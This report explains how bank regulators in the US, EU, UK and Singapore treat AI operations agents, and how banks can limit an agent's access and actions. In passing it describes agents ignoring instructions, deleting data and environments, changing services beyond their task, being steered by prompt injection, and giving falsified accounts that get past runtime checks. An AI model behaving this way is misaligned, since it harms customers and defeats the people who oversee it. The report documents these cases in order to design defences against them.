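If a bank breaks a binding rule, its supervisor can fine it or order it to change its practices, and in Britain can also fine the responsible manager. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice. A bank may lawfully depart from guidance, but may then have to explain how else it controls the risk.

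### The US guidance that leaves agents out

American banks have long had guidance on managing "models", which at first mostly meant statistical formulas for tasks such as predicting loan defaults. The 2011 version, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, called for independent validation, meaning that people who didn't build a model and aren't responsible for its use should test it.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also state that they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with the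 guidance, even for the models it covers.

In the payment incident, where a new release leaked memory, the guidance probably covers the statistical detector that scores response times but not the agent, which can do far more damage. The agencies define a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, and the detector fits that definition. The agent falls outside the guidance because it runs on generative AI. A fixed repair script is also outside it, because the agencies exclude software that only follows set rules.

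The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks, but banks still need controls on their agents. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the agencies recognised that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its controls on these systems.

The agencies also said they would soon issue a joint request for information on how banks use AI, including agents. Steptoe's mid-November account of the regulatory background does not mention the request, so the agencies had probably not issued it by then.

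### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chat assistants as well as advanced agents. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), it applies to national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks.

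The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. An agent that stops payments, for example, is an operational risk, just as a faulty script would be.

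The OCC (2026) framework starts from the principle that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, and that the agent's technical sophistication matters less.

The OCC then groups 16 components under six pillars. Each component is an area of control that AI may affect. The last column of the table shows how each pillar applies to the payment incident.

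| Pillar | What it covers | What an examiner might ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | The list of services it may roll back |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | An estimate of how many payments could fail or go out twice |
| Control | Measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Proof that the agent's login can't reach other systems |
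| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | The name of the manager who answers for it |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps critical processes going | A plan for handling incidents without the agent |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results, records of past actions, audit findings |

Most of the 16 components have familiar titles, such as privacy, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit. The control pillar is the largest, with six components. Two components appear under two pillars each. Cybersecurity is under control and resilience, and human review is under control and oversight.

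The first component, purpose and permitted use, is probably the most demanding for a team that runs an operations agent. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that a bank may set out what the agent is and isn't designed to do, which data and systems it may access, and when a person must review its work. The OCC suggests stating these limits in testable terms. For example, "May return the payment service to its previous version once per incident, and must then call an engineer" would be much easier to test than "Helps to resolve payment incidents".

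The OCC adds that a bank may treat anything an agent does outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. That would apply to one agent that Tian and colleagues tested, which often changed services that were not part of the incident it cited as its reason. Even if such a change repaired a broken service, an examiner could still ask why the agent made it.

The OCC's view of resilience includes failures in which nothing seems to be broken. According to National Law Review, an agent may keep running normally while taking harmful actions, so a bank can't rely on checks that only confirm the agent is running. The OCC also considers what happens to customers afterwards. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), a bank may need to identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and have someone independent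 verify that it has remedied the harm. If an agent sent a batch of salaries twice, the bank might have to do all of this as well as fix the software.

### Placing the payments agent in a tier

The framework ends with four illustrative risk tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether it is reversible, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the output is, and where the system came from. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC does not set a scoring formula or assign fixed controls to each tier.

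Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes a human "in the loop" as someone who approves each output or action before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop" as someone who monitors the system and can step in.

| Tier | Profile | Some of the OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little or no reversibility, high impact and at least partial autonomy | Autonomous payment agent, release of fraud holds |
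| 2, high | Acts directly or gives weighty advice, with a human on the loop and moderate to high impact | AI-assisted loan underwriting, code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions, with a human always in the loop, limited data sensitivity and reversible results | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No exposure to customer or financial data, no direct action, full human control | General code assistance, answers to staff questions |

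The OCC has not classified an agent like the one in the payment incident. The placements in the next table are my reading of the tiers, and an examiner could reasonably disagree.

| Authority level | Likely tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | 4 if the extracts contain no customer data, otherwise 3 | An engineer chooses the evidence and makes every change |
| Investigate | 3 with masked logs, 2 with free access to customer records | The agent changes nothing, but it chooses what to read |
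| Act with approval | 2 | An engineer approves each rollback, but it changes a live payment service |
| Act within limits | 1 for the payment service, 2 for less important systems | Nobody approves the action, and a failed or duplicate payment may be hard to put right |

The tiers fit an investigating agent badly. The agent takes no direct action, which is consistent with Tier 3, but Tier 3 is also meant for data of limited sensitivity, and an unmasked payment log is full of account numbers. An engineer handling an incident at night may also rely heavily on the agent's diagnosis, which would make it the kind of influential advice that the OCC puts in Tier 2. A bank that classified the agent only by what it can change would overlook both the sensitive data and the engineer's reliance on the diagnosis.

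An agent that rolls back the payment service only with a person's approval seems to fit Tier 2 better than Tier 3. The OCC puts help with changes to internal code in Tier 2, and a rollback of the payment service is at least as consequential as many such changes. Tier 3 is arguable because a person approves every rollback and the bank can reinstall the newer version, but reinstalling it doesn't reverse the payments that went wrong in the meantime.

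Code assistance appears in two tiers, depending largely on the tool's permissions. General code assistance is in Tier 4, but a tool that helps to change internal code or data access is in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify such a tool by its permissions and its potential effect on live systems, whatever its label. Steptoe also points out that giving an agent more authority can change its risk even if the model stays the same. A team that lets an investigating agent run rollbacks should therefore reconsider the agent's tier, although the team may see the change as a small settings update.

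### What a US examiner can enforce

An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to fix. OCC and FDIC standards for these findings took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the OCC's framework appeared. According to Crowell & Moring, a finding under these standards requires either an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Neither a departure from the framework nor the possibility of a future violation justifies a finding by itself. The Federal Reserve has its own approach.

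Suppose a bank lets an agent roll back releases of an internal reporting tool, and the agent's statement of purpose is vague. An examiner might raise this in conversation but would probably have no grounds for a formal finding. If the same agent had unrestricted write access to the bank's ledger, the examiner could argue that the potential loss was large enough to justify a finding before anything went wrong.

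Existing law also applies after an accident. A US bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted its services, or is reasonably likely to. The rule covers accidents as well as attacks. The agencies' examples include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages, so an agent's bad rollback could plainly qualify. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate an error that a customer reports, or longer if it provisionally refunds the money. If an agent made thousands of duplicate payments, the bank could therefore have to investigate each reported error individually.

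At the state level, New York's cybersecurity regulation requires the banks and insurers that the state licenses to limit access to sensitive systems to what each user's job needs. In May 2026 the state's regulator added an advisory on AI. Crowell & Moring report that the regulator thinks secure programming may include extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before a firm puts it into live use. This advice on code is not binding. In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a framework for state examiners.

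Examiners began asking questions before the OCC's framework. Crowell & Moring cite an October 2026 Reuters report that all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls. According to CNA, the questions also covered inferences about customers. A bank may therefore have to explain its agent to an examiner even if no binding rule mentions agents.

### Brokers

FINRA applies its existing rules to AI agents used by US brokers. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, whatever technology the firm uses. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA listed risks particular to agents, including that they may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It also suggested, as nonbinding guidance, that firms consider where to keep a person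 involved and how to track what an agent does.

A rule that doesn't mention AI can still apply to a software release, as the Knight Capital case shows. The SEC applied its market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders exceeding preset financial limits. Knight had set a limit, but its controls couldn't automatically block orders that exceeded it. Knight would have violated the rule in the same way if an AI agent had installed the new code and missed the eighth server.

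### European Union: resilience rules bind already

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It doesn't mention language models, but its requirements are binding, and several apply to operations agents more directly than anything in the American framework.

Under DORA, a firm must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to its systems in a controlled way. A more detailed regulation under the act requires whoever approves a change to be independent of those who request or implement it. An agent that drafted, approved and released its own patch would break that rule. The regulation also requires firms to base access rights on least privilege, so each agent should have access only to what its task requires.

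An agent that acts with approval can satisfy the rule on changes if the approving engineer is independent. For an agent that acts within limits, it is unclear from the texts whether approval in advance is enough. A bank could argue that it approved the rollback when it put that action on the agent's list, and that the people who wrote the list were independent of the agent's developers. A supervisor might reply that somebody has to assess each change, because a rollback that was safe last month may be dangerous today, as Knight's was.

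DORA also sets deadlines for reporting a major incident. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. that payments are failing. If it classifies the incident as major at noon, the first notice is due by 4 p.m. If it doesn't classify it until 8 a.m. the next day, the notice is due by 9 a.m. because of the 24-hour limit.

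An incident that affects a critical service is major if it passes at least two of several thresholds. One is more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function. Another is that the incident affects more than 10% of the service's customers, or more than 100,000 customers. The payment incident could easily pass both. An agent could help by counting the failed payments quickly, though the bank would have to trust the count.

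An attack can also count as a major incident without passing two thresholds if someone gains malicious, unauthorised access to a critical service's systems that may lead to data loss. Prompt injection makes this rule hard to apply because the agent had permission to read the payment log, but the attacker steering it did not. The incident seems better classified as unauthorised access, since the attacker obtained data the bank never meant to share.

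The final report has to cover the root cause. If an agent restarted the leaking payment service without first saving the contents of the service's memory, the bank might struggle to explain the fault to its supervisor a month later. DORA has separate rules on technology suppliers, which matter when another company runs the agent or its model.

### Is an operations agent "high-risk" under the AI Act?

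The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which need measures such as risk management, records and human oversight. Two of the high-risk uses listed in the act are specific to finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An agent that diagnoses memory leaks in a bank's software does not fall under either use.

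The closest other category covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including "critical digital infrastructure". The act takes that term's meaning from another EU law, which lists things like cloud services, data centres and telecoms networks under it and deals with banking separately. An agent that restarts a bank's payment service therefore probably isn't high-risk.

Giving the agent some additional tasks could change that, such as assigning incidents to engineers. Matching incidents to teams from a list of who owns which service should cause no difficulty. But if the agent assigns work based on how individual engineers behave, or scores their performance, it may fall under the act's employment category. It could then be a high-risk system even if the bank gave it no further access to its technology.

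An agent that is not itself a high-risk system can still affect one. For example, an agent that can change the settings of a credit-scoring model could alter who gets a loan while trying to fix a slow server. The bank would then have to consider whether the scoring system still met the requirements that apply to it.

These AI Act duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't affect DORA. A bank that focuses mainly on the AI Act may therefore be preparing for duties that will never apply to its operations agent while neglecting duties it already has under DORA.

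### United Kingdom: a named person is responsible

British regulators have no separate rulebook for AI. Their operational resilience rules require banks, insurers and some investment firms to identify their important business services, such as payments, and to set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption the firm could tolerate. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those tolerances during severe but plausible disruption. They must also map the people, technology and other resources each service depends on. The rules are binding, and the regulators supplement them with guidance.

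An operations agent can help a bank stay within its tolerances for disruption. If the tolerance for payments is four hours, an agent that finds a fault in 30 minutes instead of two hours leaves three and a half hours for the repair instead of two. Once engineers depend on the agent, though, the bank should include it in its map of resources and test what happens when it fails. A suitable scenario to test would be twenty copies of the agent all following the same outdated instructions.

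A bank must also notify the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) immediately if it becomes aware of anything that could stop it from serving customers adequately and could seriously harm one of them. The duty extends to events that may happen in the foreseeable future.

Under the senior managers regime, regulators approve the people in a bank's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager personally if they can show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer for failing to take such steps in overseeing the bank's supplier.

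A manager therefore can't simply blame an agent for an outage. The meaning of "reasonable steps" is less certain. A manager who approved unattended rollbacks after seeing only a supplier's demonstration would have a weak defence. The defence would be much stronger, even if the agent later failed, if the manager had seen tests on the bank's own incidents, set limits and reviewed the results. The regime gives managers a personal reason to ask how much testing is enough, but it doesn't specify an amount.

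The Prudential Regulation Authority also has guidance on model risk for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Unlike the American agencies, it defines models to include those with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes a diagnosis fits its definition more easily.

### Singapore: strict outage rules and newer AI guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) imposes some of the tightest limits on outages. Its binding notices allow a bank no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months for each critical system. The bank must notify MAS within an hour of discovering a serious incident and report on its cause within 14 days. A critical-system outage as long as DBS's ten-hour one in 2023 would be two and a half times the 12-month limit.

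After further disruptions that year, MAS barred DBS from making non-essential changes to its technology for six months. A supervisor can therefore stop a bank from releasing non-essential software changes, whether people or agents release them. Under such an order, a bank could still use an agent that only investigates, but it would have much less use for one that releases improvements.

MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under the proposal, which covers AI agents, firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls in proportion. MAS planned a 12-month transition period after issuing the final version. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter from an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes the guidelines as urging proportionate controls, but it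 doesn't establish whether MAS has finalised them. Even final MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, though MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. The letter also mentions a separate MAS framework for authorising and recording an agent's actions while it runs.

### Too few rules, or too many?

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. For almost seven months after American banks received new guidance on statistical models, they had no comparable guidance for the systems that were changing fastest.

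The OCC's framework addresses only part of this complaint. It gives banks and examiners a shared vocabulary and some useful examples, but Mayer Brown describes the wording as largely permissive, often listing what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC was also the first federal bank regulator to publish such a framework, so a bank supervised mainly by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC has less guidance. Even a careful bank can't tell when it has done enough, and careless banks can save money by doing less until something goes wrong. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee raised a similar concern in January 2026, when it called on the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about AI.

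If supervisors leave these questions open, courts and insurers may end up answering them. American Banker's article cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because there can't have been many such cases in 2021. Still, it would be expensive for a bank to learn from a court ruling after an accident which controls it should have had.

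The opposite worry is that detailed rules would freeze a practice that is still changing. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. Binding rules are slower to change, and even guidance can last a long time, as the 2011 version did. If a regulator had required banks in 2025 to put a commercial filter in front of any agent that reads logs, banks would have paid to comply and gained very little protection. Microsoft's and Google's filters missed nearly every attack that Shah hid in logs.

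That is a good argument against prescribing particular filters, models or test scores. It is much weaker against rules on who may approve a change or how much access an agent should have, because those rules don't depend on how the agent works. The EU's requirement that someone independent approve each change would have made as much sense for Knight's technicians in 2012 as it does for an agent now. American supervisors currently leave much of both the approval and access rules and the technical methods to the judgement of each bank and its examiner. They could make a few such rules binding and leave the technical methods to guidance.

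## How can an agent's access and actions be limited?

A bank can set limits at several points between an agent's decision to change something and the change itself. In the payment incident, suppose the agent has traced the memory leak to version 8.2 of the payment service, which went live that morning, and wants to roll back to version 8.1. It must send a request to the deployment tooling, which runs the rollback. Before the rollback runs, the bank can check who sent the request, whether that sender may make this change, and whether the change makes sense at that moment. The bank can also limit the damage if the rollback passes every check but is still wrong.

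These limits have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions, as Replit's coding agent did.

### A login of its own

If the agent uses an engineer's login, the deployment tooling can't distinguish between them, so the agent can do everything the engineer can. According to the Financial Times' sources, Amazon's AI tools had this kind of access when Kiro deleted an environment. A borrowed login also undermines segregation of duties, because the agent could propose the rollback and then approve it in the engineer's name. The audit record would show that the engineer did both.

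Each agent therefore needs its own identity, listed in a register with the name of the person responsible for it. For the payments agent, that might be the head of payments technology, who would confirm every few months that the agent still needs each of its permissions. If the bank runs several copies of the agent, each copy needs its own identifier so engineers can tell which one restarted a service.

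The agent's credential, the password, key or token that proves its identity, should also expire quickly. The bank might issue one that is valid for 30 minutes, and only for the payment service, when an incident opens. Anyone who finds it in a log a week later can't use it. The call that deleted PocketOS's data would have failed if the token it used had expired.

A stricter arrangement keeps the credential away from the agent. A separate program holds it and adds it to the agent's request only after the request passes the bank's checks. The agent can then use the deployment tooling but can't copy the credential into a ticket or try it on another system.

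Guda and colleagues found this hard at the consumer lender where they deployed agents. Identity systems are generally designed for employees with defined jobs, and the lender had no procedure for a program with one narrow, temporary task. Engineers therefore used accounts with excess permissions. In a regulated firm, such permissions can lead to an adverse audit finding even if nobody has misused them.

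An identity check blocks unregistered programs, expired credentials and, if the bank can detect them, borrowed logins. It doesn't stop a correctly identified agent from acting on a wrong diagnosis. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection also passes the check, because it still has its own valid login.

### Permissions for one task at a time

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems when they plan its use. To diagnose the fault in the payment incident, the agent has to search the payment service's recent logs, metrics and change records, with customer details masked where possible. It then needs a single command to repair the fault. The bank should grant access to the records and the command separately, and to the command only while there is an incident to repair.

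The bank also has to define that command narrowly. An agent with a general command line on the payment servers can delete the service's data as well as fix the service. A narrower tool would accept only the name of a service from a short list and return that service to the last version engineers approved. The agent couldn't use this tool to delete anything, because it would have no delete function. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a law firm's commentary, describes actions outside an agent's remit under this approach as "structurally unavailable rather than merely prohibited".

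A narrow tool also makes it easier to satisfy an auditor. Guda and colleagues argue that a regulated firm has to show what its agent did and that the agent could not have exceeded its task. A bank can show the second if the agent is limited to a short list of functions, but not if it has a general command line and a written instruction to be careful.

Test and live systems need separate logins too, so that a wrong name in a command produces an error message instead of an outage.

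Someone other than the author must approve a change, and the deployment tooling should verify that approval directly instead of relying on the agent to report it. Each approval should specify the exact change. If an engineer approves a rollback from version 8.2 to 8.1 but the request is for version 7.9, the tooling should refuse it. For an agent that acts within limits, someone independent of its developers should approve the list of permitted actions, and the agent must not be able to edit that list.

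Permissions don't stop an agent from taking a permitted action at the wrong time. The agent is allowed to roll back the payment service whether or not version 8.2 caused the fault, so it could misread a graph and roll back a healthy service. Even if it correctly identifies version 8.2 as the cause, the rollback could make the incident worse. Suppose version 8.2 changed the format in which the service stores payments. Version 8.1 worked last month, but it can't read the payments that 8.2 has stored since the morning.

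### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

A runtime check can take such circumstances into account because it happens just before the action. Singapore's MAS published a design for one on 3 July 2026 in the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

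SAFR is meant for agents that take actions such as sending payments, submitting trades or approving credit. Fintech News Singapore lists trials in payments, wealth management and client work but none in running IT systems, though the same steps would work for a rollback. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which share one record called the governance envelope. The agent states in this record what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. For the rollback, the envelope would name the payment service and the two versions, give the memory leak as the reason, and include the memory figures and the change record as evidence.

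The first component checks whether the agent is registered, before anything else happens. A request from an unknown program goes no further.

Next, the checkpoint retrieves the rules for the proposed action from a store called the controls repository. These rules can come from the firm's policies, regulation, product terms or a customer's instructions. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) divides them into general controls, such as limits on amounts, and AI-specific controls, such as a judgement of how good the evidence is. General controls give a definite result, while AI-specific controls often give only a probability. For the rollback, a general control might require that version 8.1 can read everything version 8.2 has stored.

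A third component, the disposition engine, then chooses one of four outcomes. Boksic lists five factors that affect the choice: whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The table shows how the outcomes apply to a rollback.

| Outcome | What happens | When a bank might choose it |
|---|---|---|
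| Deny | The rollback doesn't run | The older version can't read the stored payments |
| Escalate | The rollback waits for a person | It would interrupt thousands of payments in progress |
| Auto-execute | The rollback runs | The service is an internal reporting tool, and engineers tested its rollback this week |
| Observe | The rollback runs, and the system flags it for monitoring | The tool is the same, but the agent has never rolled it back before |

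Finally, according to Boksic, the audit log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the authority the agent was acting under, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. The log accepts only new entries, and its design makes tampering evident.

SAFR is not supervisory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Charltons Quantum, a law firm, nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its supervision. This is a prediction, but the precedents make it plausible. PYMNTS reports that MAS was still finalising its separate guidelines on AI risk in August 2026.

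### How a bad action can pass the checkpoint

The checkpoint depends heavily on the agent's own account of what it has done. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that an attacker could use injected text to produce a false but consistent account. He recommends comparing the account with an independent record of the agent's calls. His company sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sensible. For the rollback, the checkpoint could fetch the memory figures itself instead of accepting the agent's copy. It could also check that the service named in the request belongs to the incident given as the reason. One agent in the SRE-Marathon test often failed to match the two correctly.

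An action can also bypass the checkpoint. According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces an envelope before each action, or add a gateway that intercepts calls from an existing agent. The gateway seems safer for a bank because it doesn't rely on the agent to submit its own actions for checking, but it can check only the calls that pass through it.

Guda and colleagues put their checks in a similar place, between the agents and their tools. They prove that, under certain conditions, a program can check from the records of a case whether the agents followed all five of the paper's control rules. One condition is that every tool call passes through the checks. If a script calls a tool directly, the records may look complete even though the agents broke a rule. The researchers consider such bypasses the main way this kind of system fails in practice.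 A bank should therefore set up its deployment tooling to refuse any agent request that hasn't passed through the checks.

The design also writes a log entry before and after each action. If a rollback crashes halfway, the second entry is missing, so engineers know that the rollback started but didn't finish.

The proof shows only that the agents followed the rules, not that the rules or the decision were right. If somebody gave an agent the wrong permission, the agent could use it and still be following the rules.

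### Caps on the damage

Suppose nobody noticed that version 8.2 changed the storage format, so no rule blocks the rollback. Version 8.1 goes live and fails every payment it handles. The number of customers affected depends on how many servers the agent may change and how quickly the bank stops the damage:

$$N = r \cdot \frac{m}{M} \cdot t$$

Here $r$ is the number of customers who make a payment each minute, $M$ is the number of servers that share the work equally, $m$ is the number of those servers the agent may change before a further check, and $t$ is the number of minutes until the bank stops the damage.

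Suppose a bank has 6,000 customers making payments each minute, spread evenly across 100 servers. If the agent carries out a faulty rollback on all 100 servers and an engineer takes 30 minutes to step in, 180,000 customers are affected. Limiting the agent to five servers reduces that to 9,000. If an automatic check also stops the rollback after ten minutes, the number falls to 3,000.

This calculation assumes that each customer pays once and that a faulty server harms only the payments it handles. If version 8.1 wrote damaged records into a ledger that all the servers share, the harm could spread to every customer despite the cap.

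The cap also has to apply to the total number of changes. An agent that may change five servers at a time can still change all 100 in 20 steps, and 20 copies of the agent, each with its own cap, can change them all in one step. A program outside the agents should keep a single count of the changes they all make. It must be able to block the next change, whereas Knight Capital's limit couldn't block orders.

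Caps on time and the number of actions stop an agent from trying indefinitely. For example, the payments agent might have to hand the incident to an engineer after 30 minutes or three changes. The cap should block new actions but let a rollback in progress finish or undo itself, because stopping it halfway could leave the servers running different software versions, as Knight's were.

### Trying a change on a few servers first

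A cap of five servers also lets the bank test the rollback with a canary release, in which engineers change a few servers, compare their errors with those of the rest, and continue only if the results are good. The comparison is useful only if the changed servers handle real payments. Knight's staged installation revealed no problem because the orders that activated the old code arrived only after the installation was finished.

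A bank can introduce the agent itself in the same way. In their AI toolkit, Rajah & Tann recommend that firms roll agents out gradually and monitor them throughout. The payments agent might start with an internal reporting tool, where a bad rollback would delay a report rather than salary payments.

Testing the rollback in advance would catch the storage problem earlier still. Before releasing version 8.2, engineers would install it on a test copy, let it store some payments, return to version 8.1 and check that 8.1 could read them. They would also practise going back to 8.2 in case the rollback caused a new fault. If either test failed, they would take the rollback off the agent's list until they had fixed the problem.

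### What US banks changed in 2026

In November 2026 Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening control of their own agents in response to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that July. The table is based on the Hindustan Times version of the report, which gives the number of sources for each change.

| What banks were doing | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
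| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's login, and reviewing kill switches | Four |
| Restricting agents' credentials and activities, and isolating test systems from live ones | Two |
| Bringing agents into the bank's existing system for managing identities and access | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can work, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |

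An agent without access to the record of its own actions can't alter that record to hide a mistake. According to one source, the record should show which systems the agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved its actions. Another measure is to limit how much work the agent can do, which also reduces its running costs.

The report doesn't say which banks made which changes, so readers can't tell how common any of them is. Only one source reported caps on time and only one reported caps on work, but a bank that adopted every other limit would still need caps in case those limits failed. Three sources said that some of the access controls already existed and that banks had since tested, strengthened or extended them. The report therefore suggests that banks consider these limits practical, but it offers no evidence that the limits have prevented an accident.

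### Delay during an outage

Limits slow the response to an outage, which does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose the memory leak makes 40% of payments fail, and the bank first tries the rollback on five of its 100 servers for ten minutes. Payments on the other 95 keep failing at the same rate during that time, which affects 22,800 customers. If the rollback is the right fix and works at once, rolling back all 100 servers at the start would have spared those customers.

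If the rollback was wrong and version 8.1 fails every payment, the trial affects those 22,800 customers plus 3,000 on the changed servers, or 25,800 in total. An immediate rollback on every server would have affected 60,000. If all failed payments count equally, the trial is worth its cost only when the chance of a bad rollback is above 40%, the same as the current failure rate. More generally, the break-even chance is

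$$p = \frac{f}{w}$$

where $f$ is the share of payments failing now and $w$ is how many times worse a payment damaged by a bad rollback is than one that fails now. If version 8.1 might send payments twice, the bank could set $w$ at ten, and the trial would be worthwhile at any chance above 4%. A bank should therefore be quicker to roll back everywhere when the service is nearly down and the older version has passed its tests. A two-minute trial would cut the 22,800 to 4,560, but two minutes might be too short for a slow fault to appear.

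Waiting for an engineer to consider the request also takes time, and at the same failure rate 2,400 more customers are affected each minute. Boksic reports that the SAFR paper criticises firms' practice of escalating decisions through notifications, email alerts or dashboard flags without a deadline or an audit record. The bank should set a deadline for each kind of request and decide what happens if nobody answers. An unanswered request for a deletion can safely be refused, but refusing a rollback leaves payments failing.

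The checkpoint can also fail, perhaps because of the same network fault that stopped the payments. Agents should then lose the ability to make changes, but engineers need a way to roll back the service without going through the checkpoint.

### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Many permission systems check each request separately. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue that such systems miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, one transfer of $4,800 looks normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold.

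An operations agent could cause an outage in a similar way. It might turn off an alert on the main payment servers before repairing them, move payments to a standby system, and later restart the standby to install a security patch. The agent's list permits each action, but together they stop every payment while the alert is off. The rules in Guda and colleagues' design wouldn't catch this either, because they don't cover misuse of permitted actions.

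Marín and Chaudhary propose to allow an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge \hat{B}(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $S(x)$ estimates from past evidence how well the agent is likely to act, $\hat{B}(x)$ estimates the risk that isn't visible in the single action, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The hidden risk has three parts: changes in the agent's behaviour over time, unequal treatment of groups, and the danger of the whole sequence of actions. Later checks can make a decision stricter but never more lenient.

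They have built the software but haven't measured how well it works. They acknowledge that the three parts may not cover every kind of hidden risk. Their system judges sequences by looking for known patterns in an agent's past actions, so somebody has to think of a dangerous combination before the system can catch it.

A simpler rule would allow only one change at a time among the systems that handle payments, and require confirmed recovery before the next. This would prevent the restart of the standby system without a list of dangerous combinations, but it would slow the agent down when several unrelated faults occur together, as they did in SRE-Marathon. Caps on totals also catch some sequences, such as 100 servers changed five at a time, but not a harmful combination of only three actions.

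### Keeping the permissions up to date

Narrow permissions create many entries to review. A bank with 200 services, five permitted actions for each, and separate permissions for test and live copies has 2,000 entries. At five minutes per entry, a quarterly review takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. If the bank skips these reviews, the agent keeps access it no longer needs and may lack access to a service that engineers have renamed. During an outage, an engineer may then grant the agent broad access and forget to remove it, leaving that access in place unless it expires automatically.

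Guda and colleagues had to change and retest every existing tool so that it passed on the case number, which links each tool call to a customer's case. They conclude that a firm should decide what its records must contain before it builds the tools.

Guda and colleagues say that least privilege can also reduce the number of calls an agent makes, because the agent has fewer tools, and so make it less likely to exceed a supplier's usage limits. If a log service accepts 600 searches a minute and each incident requires 30, the agent can investigate at most 20 incidents a minute. But limiting which tools an agent has doesn't limit how often it uses them, so the bank would still need to cap calls.

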